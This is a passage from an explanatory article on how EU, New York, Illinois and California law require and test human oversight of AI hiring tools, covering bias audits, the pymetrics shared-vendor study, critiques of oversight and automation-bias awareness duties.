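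Some tools may be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will cover a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether the Act covers a recruitment platform that releases a new version every month, as Talenteria says it does, will depend largely on which updates count as significant design changes.

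The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. From February 2025, employers had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the new text, they have to "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An employer could therefore meet the literacy duty by running a course, even if nobody who attended could work out how many of a tool's recommendations are wrong. The separate requirement for competent overseers is stricter, but it does not apply until December 2027.

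Until then, applicants have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A hiring score might also count if recruiters almost always follow it.

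### What a New York audit measures

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias within the year before use, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate two figures for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The selection rate is the share of the group that the tool moves forward, and

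impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor can do all these calculations without knowing which applicants were suitable. In the hypothetical audit below, the tool treats the two groups equally by the law's measure.

| | Group A | Group B |
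|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants recommended | 160 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 32% | 32% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Suitable applicants among those recommended | 80 | 32 |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 50% | 20% |

For group B the tool does no better than random selection, since a fifth of that group is suitable anyway. The published summary would show only the selection rates and impact ratios, so it would give a recruiter no reason to treat recommendations from group B differently. The audit is still useful for its main purpose of revealing whether a tool passes over some groups more often than others.

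Whether the law applies also depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. Under the city's rules, it applies if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that this discretion has limited the law's effect. An employer may sincerely believe that its recruiters make up their own minds, but people's accounts of how far they relied on a tool are unreliable.

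An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect from January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring or promotion in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not require them to measure or report the tool's error rate.

California's privacy regulator came closer to defining what an overseer must understand. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and employers already using such tools have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer could meet all three conditions and still accept nearly every recommendation.

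### One vendor and 156 employers

Pooling an audit's figures can hide differences between jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found this in the pymetrics records, which cover about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.90. That is above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators may suspect discrimination.

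The researchers then analysed each position separately, counting it as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, 10.6% of positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions. As an extreme example of how pooling could hide this, the researchers describe a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but could still have equal selection rates overall.

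New York's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. An employer could therefore publish a reassuring ratio that has little bearing on the job it is filling. Separate figures for each position would fix this, although positions with few applicants would give erratic results. The researchers left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and only about 40% of all applicants had reported it.

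When employers use the same vendor, several of them can also reject the same person. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so different employers' models assessed an applicant on the same results. In addition, 42 models screened applicants for positions at more than one company. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have received none (0.418⁴). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none.

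The researchers tested whether these applicants were unsuited to every job by having pymetrics run 939 people through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But in a simulation where people applied only to positions linked to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

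For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison does not prove that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections.

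The study also doesn't show that the rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. But it does identify a pattern that an overseer at a single company can't see, since a recruiter who looks at a low-scoring application sees one rejection and not the nine others that the same person may have received. If recruiters at each company read a random sample of low-scoring applications, they might reverse some of these rejections, but only a regulator or the vendor could find out how many people were being rejected everywhere they applied.

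### Whether the law should rely on overseers

Critics argue that laws like the AI Act give people a task they have not been shown to do well. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raised this concern in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper lists 12 flawed assumptions, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. It warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

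The Supervisor's paper defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. The manager in the earlier promotion example could override the tool, but got fewer cases right than the tool would have alone. If quality is measured by the number of correct decisions, the manager's oversight would not be meaningful. However, the paper does not interpret the law, so an employer could fall short of its definition and still comply with the law.

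The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that government agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes why this is difficult in practice. Checklists are cheap but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Experiments are more informative, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to another workplace. Tests with planted cases are one possible compromise.

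The case for oversight rests on fairness as well as accuracy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three ways oversight might make decisions fairer: correcting errors and bias, making someone accountable, and allowing for empathy and context. The experiments mostly concern the first. A teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings can take that into account, and a recruiter could do the same with the reason for a gap in someone's CV. The recruiter might make a better decision with information the tool never had, or might decide that fairness matters more than a slightly better forecast.

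Accountability is a reason to make a named person responsible for a decision, even if that person predicts no better than the tool. Being accountable may also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But the person may also become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation. It would be unfair to blame a recruiter who has two minutes for each application and no error figures, because that recruiter has little control over the result.

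Oversight also gives applicants someone to appeal to. A rejected applicant can point out that the software misread a foreign degree, and a reviewer can check. This is easier than routine oversight because the applicant has told the reviewer where to look. Experiments in which people had to spot errors unaided are therefore weak evidence against appeals. But an appeal helps only people who know that a tool assessed them and can find out enough to challenge the result.

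Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly delivers these benefits. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight. Many critics would agree with these arguments for better oversight. The main disagreement is over what should happen when nobody has evidence that the overseers can catch mistakes. Green would make the agency produce that evidence before using the system, whereas the Act allows the system to be used if the provider and deployer meet their duties.

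### What a duty of awareness can change

The duty on automation bias could help in practice. Providers would have to address the problem in the product and its instructions, and a recruiter pressed to accept every score could cite the law when asking for more time. Employers would also find it harder to claim that nobody had foreseen the risk.

Its effect on decisions is less certain, since warnings made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's.

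A warning can also make people doubt everything a little more, which would not help. Suppose awareness training makes the manager in the promotion example, whose tool is right 80% of the time, override another 5% of its answers, right and wrong alike. The manager then accepts 85% of the right answers instead of 90%, and corrects 35% of the wrong ones instead of 30%:

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75

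The manager is more aware of automation bias and catches more of the tool's errors, but makes worse decisions overall, with accuracy falling from 78% to 75%. To do better, the manager would need a way to tell which answers to doubt.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the employer and depends partly on things the provider does not control, such as how the work is organised. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce as well, because to prove that the bias affected a hiring decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased recruiter would have decided, which is often unknown.

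They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness. The existing text may leave some room for that, because Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and a regulator could read that word as a demand for results. The regulator could then ask an employer how many planted errors its recruiters caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected, which a certificate from a course on automation bias would not show.
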